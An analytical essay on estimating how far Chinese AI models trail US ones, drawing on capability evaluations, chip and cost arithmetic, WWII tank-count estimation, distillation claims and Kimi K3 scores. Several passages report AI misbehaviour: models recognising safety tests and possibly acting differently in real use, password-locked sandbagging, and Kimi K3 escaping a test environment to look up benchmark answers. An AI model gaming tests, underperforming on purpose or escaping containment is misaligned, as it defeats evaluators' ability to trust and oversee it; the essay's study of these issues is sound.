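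A larger budget might help the rival too. Costa notes that testing at one fixed budget can understate some models and change their ranking. Equal token limits also mean unequal spending when prices differ. At the time of UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so someone using V4 Pro could have made about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But on the short cyber tasks, budget made little difference to the lag. UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and added 26 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed-weight models.

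For its July capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without system-level safeguards, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. This made the conditions more equal, even though CAISI removed nothing from GLM-5.2, because a model that a tester downloads and runs has no such filters unless the tester adds them. CAISI left every model's trained tendency to refuse in place.

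That tendency could still have made the Chinese scores understate what the models can do, since anyone with a model's weights can train it out. The tests suggest it had little effect. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop software attacks. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's short tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

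## Checking claims against chips, computing power and cost

Direct tests work only on models that a tester can run, and they don't show how much a model cost or how many more like it a country could build. To estimate those, an analyst needs evidence such as chips, factories and spending. Allied analysts faced a similar problem in estimating German tank production during the Second World War, and largely solved it using the serial numbers that German factories stamped on tank parts.

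### German tanks

In early 1943 a small group at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, explain that the Germans used serial numbers to trace defects and manage spare parts. The Germans could not easily have falsified the numbers without confusing their own repair depots.

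Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to *N*, and the Allies capture *k* of them at random. The highest number they see is *m*. Of the numbers up to *m*, nobody has seen *m* − *k*, and these fall into *k* gaps, one below each captured tank. The average gap is therefore (*m* − *k*)/*k*. The gap above *m* should be about as long as the others, so

*N* ≈ *m* + (*m* − *k*)/*k* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

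If the captured tanks have the numbers 14, 31, 58, 75 and 92, there are 87 unseen numbers below 92 in five gaps, an average of 17.4 per gap. The estimate is 92 + 17.4, or about 109 tanks.

*Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives the same formula more formally. The probability that *m* is the highest number in the sample is the number of ways to choose the other *k* − 1 tanks from the *m* − 1 lower numbers, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* tanks from *N*. The average of *m*, weighted by these probabilities, is *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). Setting this equal to the highest number observed and solving for *N* gives the formula.

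The estimate quickly becomes more precise as the sample grows. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) gives its standard deviation as roughly the true total divided by the sample size (*N*/*k*). With five tanks and a highest number of 92, the true total could plausibly be as high as 165. With 20 tanks and the same highest number, the estimate would be 96 and the plausible maximum about 105.

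In practice, the tank chassis numbers had gaps, because the Germans gave each new model a block of 100 numbers and often left the end of the block unused. The analysts noticed this because 37 percent of the Mark I numbers in their sample fell in the first quarter of a block and only 18 percent in the last, and they reduced their estimates accordingly. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they ran in one or two unbroken series. The samples also weren't random. Aircraft tires made up almost 60 percent of the tire sample but only 15 percent of production, because many came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts therefore treated aircraft and truck tires separately.

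Ruggles and Brodie compare the results for tanks with a joint British and American intelligence estimate from August 1942 and with the records of the German armaments ministry.

| Month | German records | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the embassy group started work after the conventional estimate came out and could use documents captured later. But the conventional figures for 1940 and 1941 were also made in hindsight, and they were still too high, by a factor of about eight for 1940 and six for 1941.

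The embassy group's estimate of Panther tanks was a harder test. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies heard rumors that Germany was building large numbers of Panthers, although British and American troops had met only one. The group examined the wheels of two captured Panthers, where each tire mold had left its own number on the rubber. They had about 20 tires from one manufacturer. The highest mold number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about three, so they estimated 80 molds. British manufacturers told them how many wheels a mold could produce. After subtracting spares, the group estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, and German records later showed 276. The close match was partly luck, because the group had to assume that the wheel plants were working at full capacity. The method corrected an underestimate this time, rather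 than an overestimate as in the table.

It failed badly on assault guns, which are guns mounted on a tank chassis. The estimates were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943 because the people collecting numbers in the field had neglected these vehicles. One collector was known as "Panther-happy", after the Panther tank. A separate count of guns pointed to the right figure, but nobody adopted it.

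The analysts made the opposite error with the V-1 flying bomb. They counted components and estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true number was probably no more than 6,000. The component factories had kept working while a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly. The analysts could see that their figures didn't fit the number of launches, but they couldn't explain why.

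### What the Soviet Union spent on defense

The CIA had to work in the other direction. It could count Soviet weapons but couldn't see what they cost, so it estimated what American factories would have charged for each one, converted the dollars into rubles, and added pay and other expenses. The total as a share of national product was the defense "burden".

In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defense burden to 11 to 13 percent, from less than 8 percent a year earlier. According to a later CIA history, the estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1975 rose from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion. Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977) traced the change partly to classified Soviet documents that two American analysts had obtained covertly. The documents showed that the CIA's spending figure for 1970 was about half what it should have been.

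The CIA's estimates of the number of Soviet weapons hardly changed, because the agency had not derived them from budgets. It attributed about 90 percent of the increase in estimated spending to a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. If an analyst has counted 1,000 tanks and learns that each cost 200,000 rubles instead of 100,000, the estimated bill doubles but the number of tanks stays the same. On this account, Moscow was in a worse position than the CIA had thought, because it was paying much more for the same forces.

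Business Week doubted that prices explained everything. It calculated that the estimate for weapons and military construction had roughly quadrupled. For prices alone to explain that, Soviet arms factories would have had to be only a quarter as efficient as the CIA had assumed. Some critics thought the agency had also underrated the weapons' quality. After Israel captured Soviet armored vehicles in 1973, for example, analysts found that the vehicles had costly protection against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If the agency had underrated quality, Soviet forces were more capable than it had thought, as well as more expensive. The critics had reason to press the point, because the 90 percent figure was the CIA's own assessment of its error.

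After raising its figure, the CIA missed a slowdown. It kept reporting that Soviet defense spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, until a 1982 review found that weapons purchases had been flat since about 1975. The Defense Department and the CIA's own senior officials strongly resisted the new estimate when the agency published it in 1983, during President Reagan's military build-up.

### The cost of DeepSeek V3

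A similar confusion between cost and capability arose over DeepSeek's V3 model. In its technical report of December 2024, the company said training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 modified to meet American export limits. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to about $5.6 million. Many commentators took this as the whole cost of building a leading AI model, while others thought the figure had to be false. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

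An outsider can check it with a standard approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For every token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it uses. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations. "Active" matters because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

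6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The reported chip-hours equal about 10 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the total operations in the training run by that number gives roughly 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can theoretically perform about 990 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. V3's training therefore ran at 33 percent of the 16-bit maximum, or 17 percent of the 8-bit maximum. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 16-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's rate is unremarkable.

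The check could have exposed a large lie. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to perform about 2,300 trillion operations a second, which is more than an H800 can do. But the check would not catch every false claim. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because the weights are public, but only DeepSeek can confirm the number of training tokens. If it had used 30 trillion tokens instead of the 14.8 trillion it reported, the rate would still have been only a third of the H800's 8-bit maximum.

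So the claim about the final training run holds up, but that figure doesn't cover the total cost of development. DeepSeek's report said that it left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The company uses those servers for several years and for many purposes, so only part of that amount should be counted toward V3. The full cost of developing V3 is somewhere between the two figures, and outsiders don't know it.

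A fair comparison needs the same kind of cost on both sides. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, V3's final run cost about a fifth as much. V3 came later, so some of that difference was to be expected. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. Amodei was arguing for tighter chip controls and had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his main point, that DeepSeek was efficient but not by a factor of a hundred, was sound.

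### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually compare chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues for measuring operations per second rather than counting chips, since many of China's are weak. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Counting them as equal would overstate Huawei's output by the same factor.

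Chinese developers have four sources of computing power: legally imported chips, chips made in China, smuggled chips, and chips rented remotely in foreign data centers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents for all chips from the leading designers. On those figures, China's share would be about 14 percent, with a range of 9 to 24 percent.

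Legal imports are the easiest to trace. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them reduced-performance models. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in diverted or missing chips through 2025. Because the authorities and reporters miss many cases, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says the documented chips equal about a quarter of what China got legally or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's total at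 the median estimate, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consists of servers priced at about $35,000 per H100-equivalent, it would account for about 90,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's lowest smuggling estimate. Most of the smuggling would have had to take other routes or go unrecorded by customs in both countries.

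Customs records also miss rented chips, which never enter China. ChinaTalk's companion article, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, works around this by estimating how much computation Chinese companies perform and dividing by the average amount each chip performs. The result depends heavily on the share of all Chinese chips that are running at any moment, which the article puts at 10 to 30 percent, with a central estimate of 20. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents. If the true share were 10 percent, the total would be about double the central estimate. The method is therefore useful as a cross-check for gross errors but too uncertain to establish how much smuggling there is.

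Estimates of China's own chip production vary even more. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, an American advantage of 43 to 111 times. Elsewhere the institute put the advantage at 21 to 49 times, depending on the type of arithmetic used for the comparison and assuming no exports or smuggling. The first estimate covers only Huawei, which may explain part of the difference. The institute was warning against selling China more American chips, and a large lead makes those sales look more damaging.

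SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by contrast, estimates that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's processors, it could make tens of millions a year. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to produce and which SemiAnalysis regards as the bottleneck. Counting only processors would repeat the mistake analysts made with the V-1, when they counted components and overlooked the shortage of sheet metal. The memory shortage could also end quickly, and an analyst who had tracked only finished chips might then be surprised by how many processors had been stockpiled.

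These totals are a weak check on the quality of any one Chinese model. If every chip in ChinaTalk's estimate ran as fast as DeepSeek's did, they could repeat V3's entire training run in about an hour. A model that needed 100 times as much computation would take 100,000 chips nearly four months to train. Those chips are under 4 percent of the national total, but a single company would have to assemble them. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that competition among Chinese companies makes this difficult.

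The arithmetic is more useful when applied to one company at a time. A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at the same speed for 90 days, could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If it claimed a training run ten times larger, it would be either exaggerating or using chips the analyst had missed. The analyst often couldn't tell which, because the high and low estimates of smuggling differ by more than a factor of five.

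### Distillation

A model can also be better than its developer's computing power suggests if the developer distilled a stronger model, which means sending that model large numbers of questions and training the new one on its answers. The formula for training computation counts only the new model's training, not the resources used to develop the stronger model.

DeepSeek measured the effect in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on a 2024 mathematics contest. The same base model scored 47 percent after more than 10,000 steps of trial-and-error training. Qwen models may have been trained on some of that contest's questions, but both versions started from the same model, so this doesn't explain the gap between them. DeepSeek concluded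 that copying a stronger model is cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale training.

American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to extract outputs from American models through disguised access routes. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from other firms, but it did not publish the logs. It also cited the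 findings in support of chip controls, arguing that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are.

The three companies did not immediately reply to reporters. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying V3 model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This could also explain why V3's output sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, which many people had taken as proof of deliberate copying.

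Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they explain some models' progress better than others'. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, all 16 million would total 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is negligible for teaching a model general knowledge but a lot for teaching it to reason or use tools, as the experiment with 800,000 examples shows. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have made a large difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of the number of examples in its own experiment, so Claude's answers alone probably explain little of DeepSeek's progress. But Anthropic may have missed some accounts, and it said that DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, which can improve a model without copying any text.

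An analyst who finds a Chinese model stronger than its known inputs imply therefore has at least three possible explanations: better methods, undisclosed chips and distillation. They lead to different forecasts. A developer with better methods could overtake its rivals if it got more chips, and one with undisclosed chips may already be training something larger. A developer that depends on distillation needs continued access to a stronger model, so its forward-looking lag should grow if American companies release their best models later or block suspicious accounts more effectively, even if its current model is only a few months behind.

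## Allowing for capability that is not on display

Direct tests and chip counts cover only what outsiders can reach. A rival may have models it has not released, or may have weakened a model before releasing it. To judge how likely that is, an analyst needs some idea of when people reveal a secret advantage rather than hide it. Scholars have studied this mostly for weapons.

### When states reveal and when they conceal

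*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) calls a military capability clandestine if it depends on secrecy. For example, a method of tracking enemy submarines may stop working once the enemy knows about it, because the enemy can build quieter submarines, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it. A clandestine capability deters nobody while it stays secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that announcing it may not help either, because a rival will probably doubt the announcement, and a demonstration may show the rival what to fix.

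Green and Long's "Conceal or Reveal?" argues that a state's choice to reveal or hide a military capability depends mainly on whether it has other ways to do the same job, and on how quickly the rival could respond. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so the Americans kept quiet. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released its recordings of Soviet air defense radio traffic. It had other ways of listening, and it expected the Soviet air defense forces to be slow to change their procedures.

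Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy could track them and kept this secret, until John Walker's spy ring told Moscow. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles so their submarines could stay near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of their tracking ability, and this time admirals discussed it openly in Congress. Long explains in a 2021 interview for International Security, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, that the Americans had become confident the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines. They wanted to convince Moscow that competing was hopeless.

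States can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had still found no Soviet system for countering stealth aircraft.

This is a theory of incentives supported mainly by one detailed case, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how often a given state will hide something. A dramatic disclosure can also come from weakness. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists compensating for battlefield weakness among the reasons states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis.

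### A company, a government and an army

A general-purpose AI model keeps working after a rival learns that it exists. The main drawback of showing it is that competitors can copy it, but a company that never shows its model has no customers. Moonshot AI also has a reason to show its best work to investors. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was valued at about $50 billion and hoped to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

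Moonshot has good reason to hide its chips, because the White House accused it in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia processors (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Analysts should therefore expect to see more of a Chinese company's models than of the computers behind them.

The Chinese government has mixed incentives. It gains prestige from strong models, but in October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the rules take effect, a company with an excellent hacking model would have a legal reason not to release it abroad.

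The most fragile secret an army or intelligence service holds is a particular flaw in an enemy's software, since a programmer may be able to fix it in a day. A model that finds such flaws is harder to counter, because fixing one flaw doesn't stop it from finding others. A military could reveal that it has a strong hacking model and still hide every flaw the model has found. It could also keep the model itself secret, so public evidence of AI capability is probably least complete for cyberattack.

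Secrecy can also make a capability less useful. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) argues that weapons kept completely secret tend to underperform because nobody practices with them under realistic conditions. Similarly, a secret model that only twenty people may use will not change how an army fights, because the rest of the army cannot practice with it.

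### Unreleased and closed models

Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited release in April 2026, though it may not have been identical to the released one. The wider public waited until June 9, 15 weeks after the employees got their version, for Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about as capable as Mythos Preview.

Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Suppose the follower releases a model *G* months after the leader released an equally good one. If the leader had finished its model *w*<sub>L</sub> months before release, and the follower *w*<sub>F</sub> months before, then

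lag between finished models = *G* + *w*<sub>L</sub> − *w*<sub>F</sub>.

If American companies wait three and a half months to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait two weeks, a five-month lag between releases means an eight-month lag between finished models. If the Americans wait six weeks and the Chinese four months, the lag between finished models is two and a half months. Analysts know something about the American waits because American companies publish some of the dates, but they know much less about the Chinese waits.

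scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in mid-2026 because they were unsure of the legal position on models with dangerous cyber and weapons abilities. That is a guess, but if it is right, it would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

A developer can also release a model but keep its weights private. Alibaba, which built its reputation on open-weight models, did this with Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* reports that the company said the model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A closed model works much like the stealth deception, since customers see what it can do but competitors cannot examine its weights, though they can still train their own models on its answers.

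Closed Chinese models cause two problems for an analyst. Comparisons that cover only open-weight models leave them out, so they overstate China's lag if its best model is closed. Testers must also trust that the developer's service gives them the same version as other customers.

### A hacking score lowered on purpose

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

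Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of tasks and the released version on 81 percent. Kimi K3, released 14 weeks earlier, had succeeded on 33.3 percent.

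These figures suggest that the removals hid roughly four weeks of progress. In log-odds, the unfiltered version gained 2.95 over Kimi K3 and the released version gained 2.14, so the removals took away 27 percent of 14 weeks' progress. The estimate assumes that progress was steady, and all three scores are Moonshot's own.

An outsider who tested only the released weights would find the lower score and could not know about the higher one. The stronger version may still exist inside the company, and anyone with the released weights could try to train some of the missing skill back in. An analyst who also tested other Chinese models would miss less of the country's capability. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, according to Moonshot.

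The policy behind the cut may matter more than its size. Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to this policy, its open-weight models will always trail the frontier in hacking, however good its internal models become. Test results from groups such as UK AISI would then reflect Moonshot's release policy as well as its ability.

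The announcement also serves Moonshot's interests, because it makes the company look responsible and advertises a higher score that nobody outside can check. The 90.5 percent score is therefore weaker evidence than the 81 percent score, which outsiders can test by running the weights.

### Models that recognize a test

A model might also hide an ability without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), the researchers gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI fictional scenarios, originally written by Anthropic, that threatened the model's goals or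 continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

This finding concerns safety behavior rather than ability. A model that suspects it is being tested may decline to blackmail an imaginary executive but still blackmail someone in real use. It has no such obvious reason to get a mathematics problem wrong. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* treats pretending to be safe and deliberately doing badly on ability tests as separate problems, and Neo Research's scenarios concern the first.

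Models could deliberately underperform on tests, because they seem to have the information needed to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined, including two from Alibaba, distinguished internally between the two. But American models also recognize tests. If recognition lowered scores, it would lower theirs too, and the gap between countries would change only by the difference between the two reductions.

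Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Constantin writes that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up the benchmark's answers online.

When a model's weights are open, testers can check directly for hidden ability. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the ability without the password. Testers could give a Chinese model similar training and see whether its score rises by more than the extra practice would explain. They could also choose tasks that models rarely recognize as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how recognizable a benchmark is.

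### From a good model to national power

Even a perfect estimate of a rival's best model would leave out how many copies the rival can run. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Each parameter used takes roughly two operations, so a token takes about 208 billion. Suppose an H100 chip averages a tenth of its theoretical maximum of 990 trillion operations a second, because moving data in and out of memory slows it down. It would then produce about 480 tokens a second. If each AI agent needs 50 tokens a second, 100,000 of these chips could run nearly a million agents at once.

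A tenfold advantage in chips would shrink to about threefold if the leader's model needed three times as many operations per token. An efficient model can therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips.

People also have to use the models. The United States had the best models, but Stanford University's 2026 AI Index ranked it 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore (cited in The Cipher Brief, 2026).

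Armed forces are slower still to adopt AI. The Cipher Brief argues that a three-to-six-month lead in models is effectively meaningless in military terms because armies take years to absorb AI. That is convincing for anything that has to work with weapons, command systems and trained crews, but less so for cyberattack. A small team can start using a new model for cyberattack the week it appears, so a lead of a few months could matter a lot there.

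Military units may also have to work without a network connection. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the military cannot build them into equipment in the field. An army can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the model's size limits which computers can run it. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of about 18 H100s, so a drone would need a much smaller and weaker model.

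### What is known about Chinese military use

The public evidence consists mostly of research papers, purchase notices and American accusations. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, who had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. The underlying model was American and by then well behind the frontier, so the paper is a sign of interest in such tools but a poor guide to the quality of Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen army purchase notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. A notice shows what a unit wants to buy, but the unit may never receive or use it.

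According to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited in The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese army's effort to modernize its healthcare. That could mean anything from scheduling appointments to treating the wounded, and it reveals little about targeting or command. The Cipher Brief also reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. The listing is a legal judgment about the companies' military ties and doesn't show what the army does with their models.

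None of this shows how well any system works. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so analysts have no combat record to check against. They are in roughly the same position as analysts of the Russian army before February 2022. It is reasonable to conclude that the Chinese army is trying out language models in many places, but the public doesn't have the evidence to say whether it is ahead of or behind the American military in using them.

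### Putting a limit on the hidden lead

An analyst who cannot see a rival's unreleased models can still estimate how good they could plausibly be. The developer has been at work since the day it finished the model it last released. Its best internal model can therefore be ahead of that release by about

hidden lead = pace of improvement × (months the released model waited + months since its release).

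The pace can come from past releases. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaling01 finds that Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year and Anthropic's, the fastest, by 25. (Anthropic's figure is 18.1 without the inferred score for Mythos Preview.)

The wait between finishing a model and releasing it is harder to estimate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. The new model came out 14 weeks after Kimi K3, so if most of the extra training took place during those weeks, the time between finishing and releasing the model was well under 14 weeks. Moonshot may have started the extra training earlier, however, so an analyst might allow for a wait of one to four months.

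The table applies this to July 16, 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3. A preliminary estimate by scaling01 put Kimi K3 at 155.5 points, while Mythos Preview was at about 161.

| Wait before release | Best hidden model at Moonshot's usual pace | Best hidden model at Anthropic's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 156.7 | 157.6 |
| 2 months | 157.8 | 159.7 |
| 4 months | 160.1 | 163.9 |

If Moonshot had a hidden model as good as Mythos Preview that day, that model would have been nearly five months ahead of Moonshot's own release at the company's usual pace of improvement, or more than two and a half months ahead at Anthropic's pace. Neither lead is impossible. But the scores are uncertain by several points, and Anthropic had presumably improved on Mythos Preview by then too.

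The limit also loosens as a release ages. By late October, just before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Moonshot had had three more months to improve. With a two-month wait, its best internal model would have reached between 161 and 162 points at the company's usual pace.

This calculation assumes that the hidden model comes from ordinary progress. A much larger secret training run could produce a model that exceeds the limit, so the analyst has to check whether the developer has enough chips for one. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure), the run would take about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 66 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents running at the speed DeepSeek achieved. A run ten times larger would take almost two years on the same chips. With 100,000 chips it would again take 66 days, but the company could not use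 those chips to serve customers during that time.

The answer therefore depends on chips that the analyst may have missed. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300s. The article doesn't say how many, so an analyst can run the calculation with a low and a high chip count and report both results.

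A secret government program would also need tens of thousands of chips, the electricity to run them, and researchers who could otherwise work for Moonshot or DeepSeek. The government would need fewer resources if it used a company's unreleased model, or a version like the one that scored 90.5 percent, and added military data. In that case, the limit on the company's hidden lead would also be a fair limit on the government's, apart from whatever the military data adds.

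As with Iraq in 2002, silence is not evidence of concealment, and Chinese developers say little about most of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 releases. A thorough search for a large, unexplained cluster of chips would be more informative than a developer's silence.

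The analyst can check the limit against the next release. If the new model scores well above it, the assumed pace, wait or chip count was too low.

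## Combining the evidence into one estimate: the case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its weights became public on July 27. By the end of the month, an analyst could find equally good numbers for concluding that China had caught up or that it was about half a year behind. A government that wanted a single estimate had to decide how much to rely on each number.

### The evidence at the end of July

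Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (The Decoder) reports that Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on Arena's front-end coding test and Fable 5 scored 1,631. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which combined nine tests. The Decoder lists Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

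Axios concluded that America had lost its commanding lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

A private test provided better evidence of near-parity. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks involving thousands of files, second only to Fable 5's 1,574. Because the tasks are unpublished, Moonshot could not easily have trained on them. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so the lag on this test was 1.2 months. However, Kimi K3 needed nearly an hour per task, and the test covers only office work.

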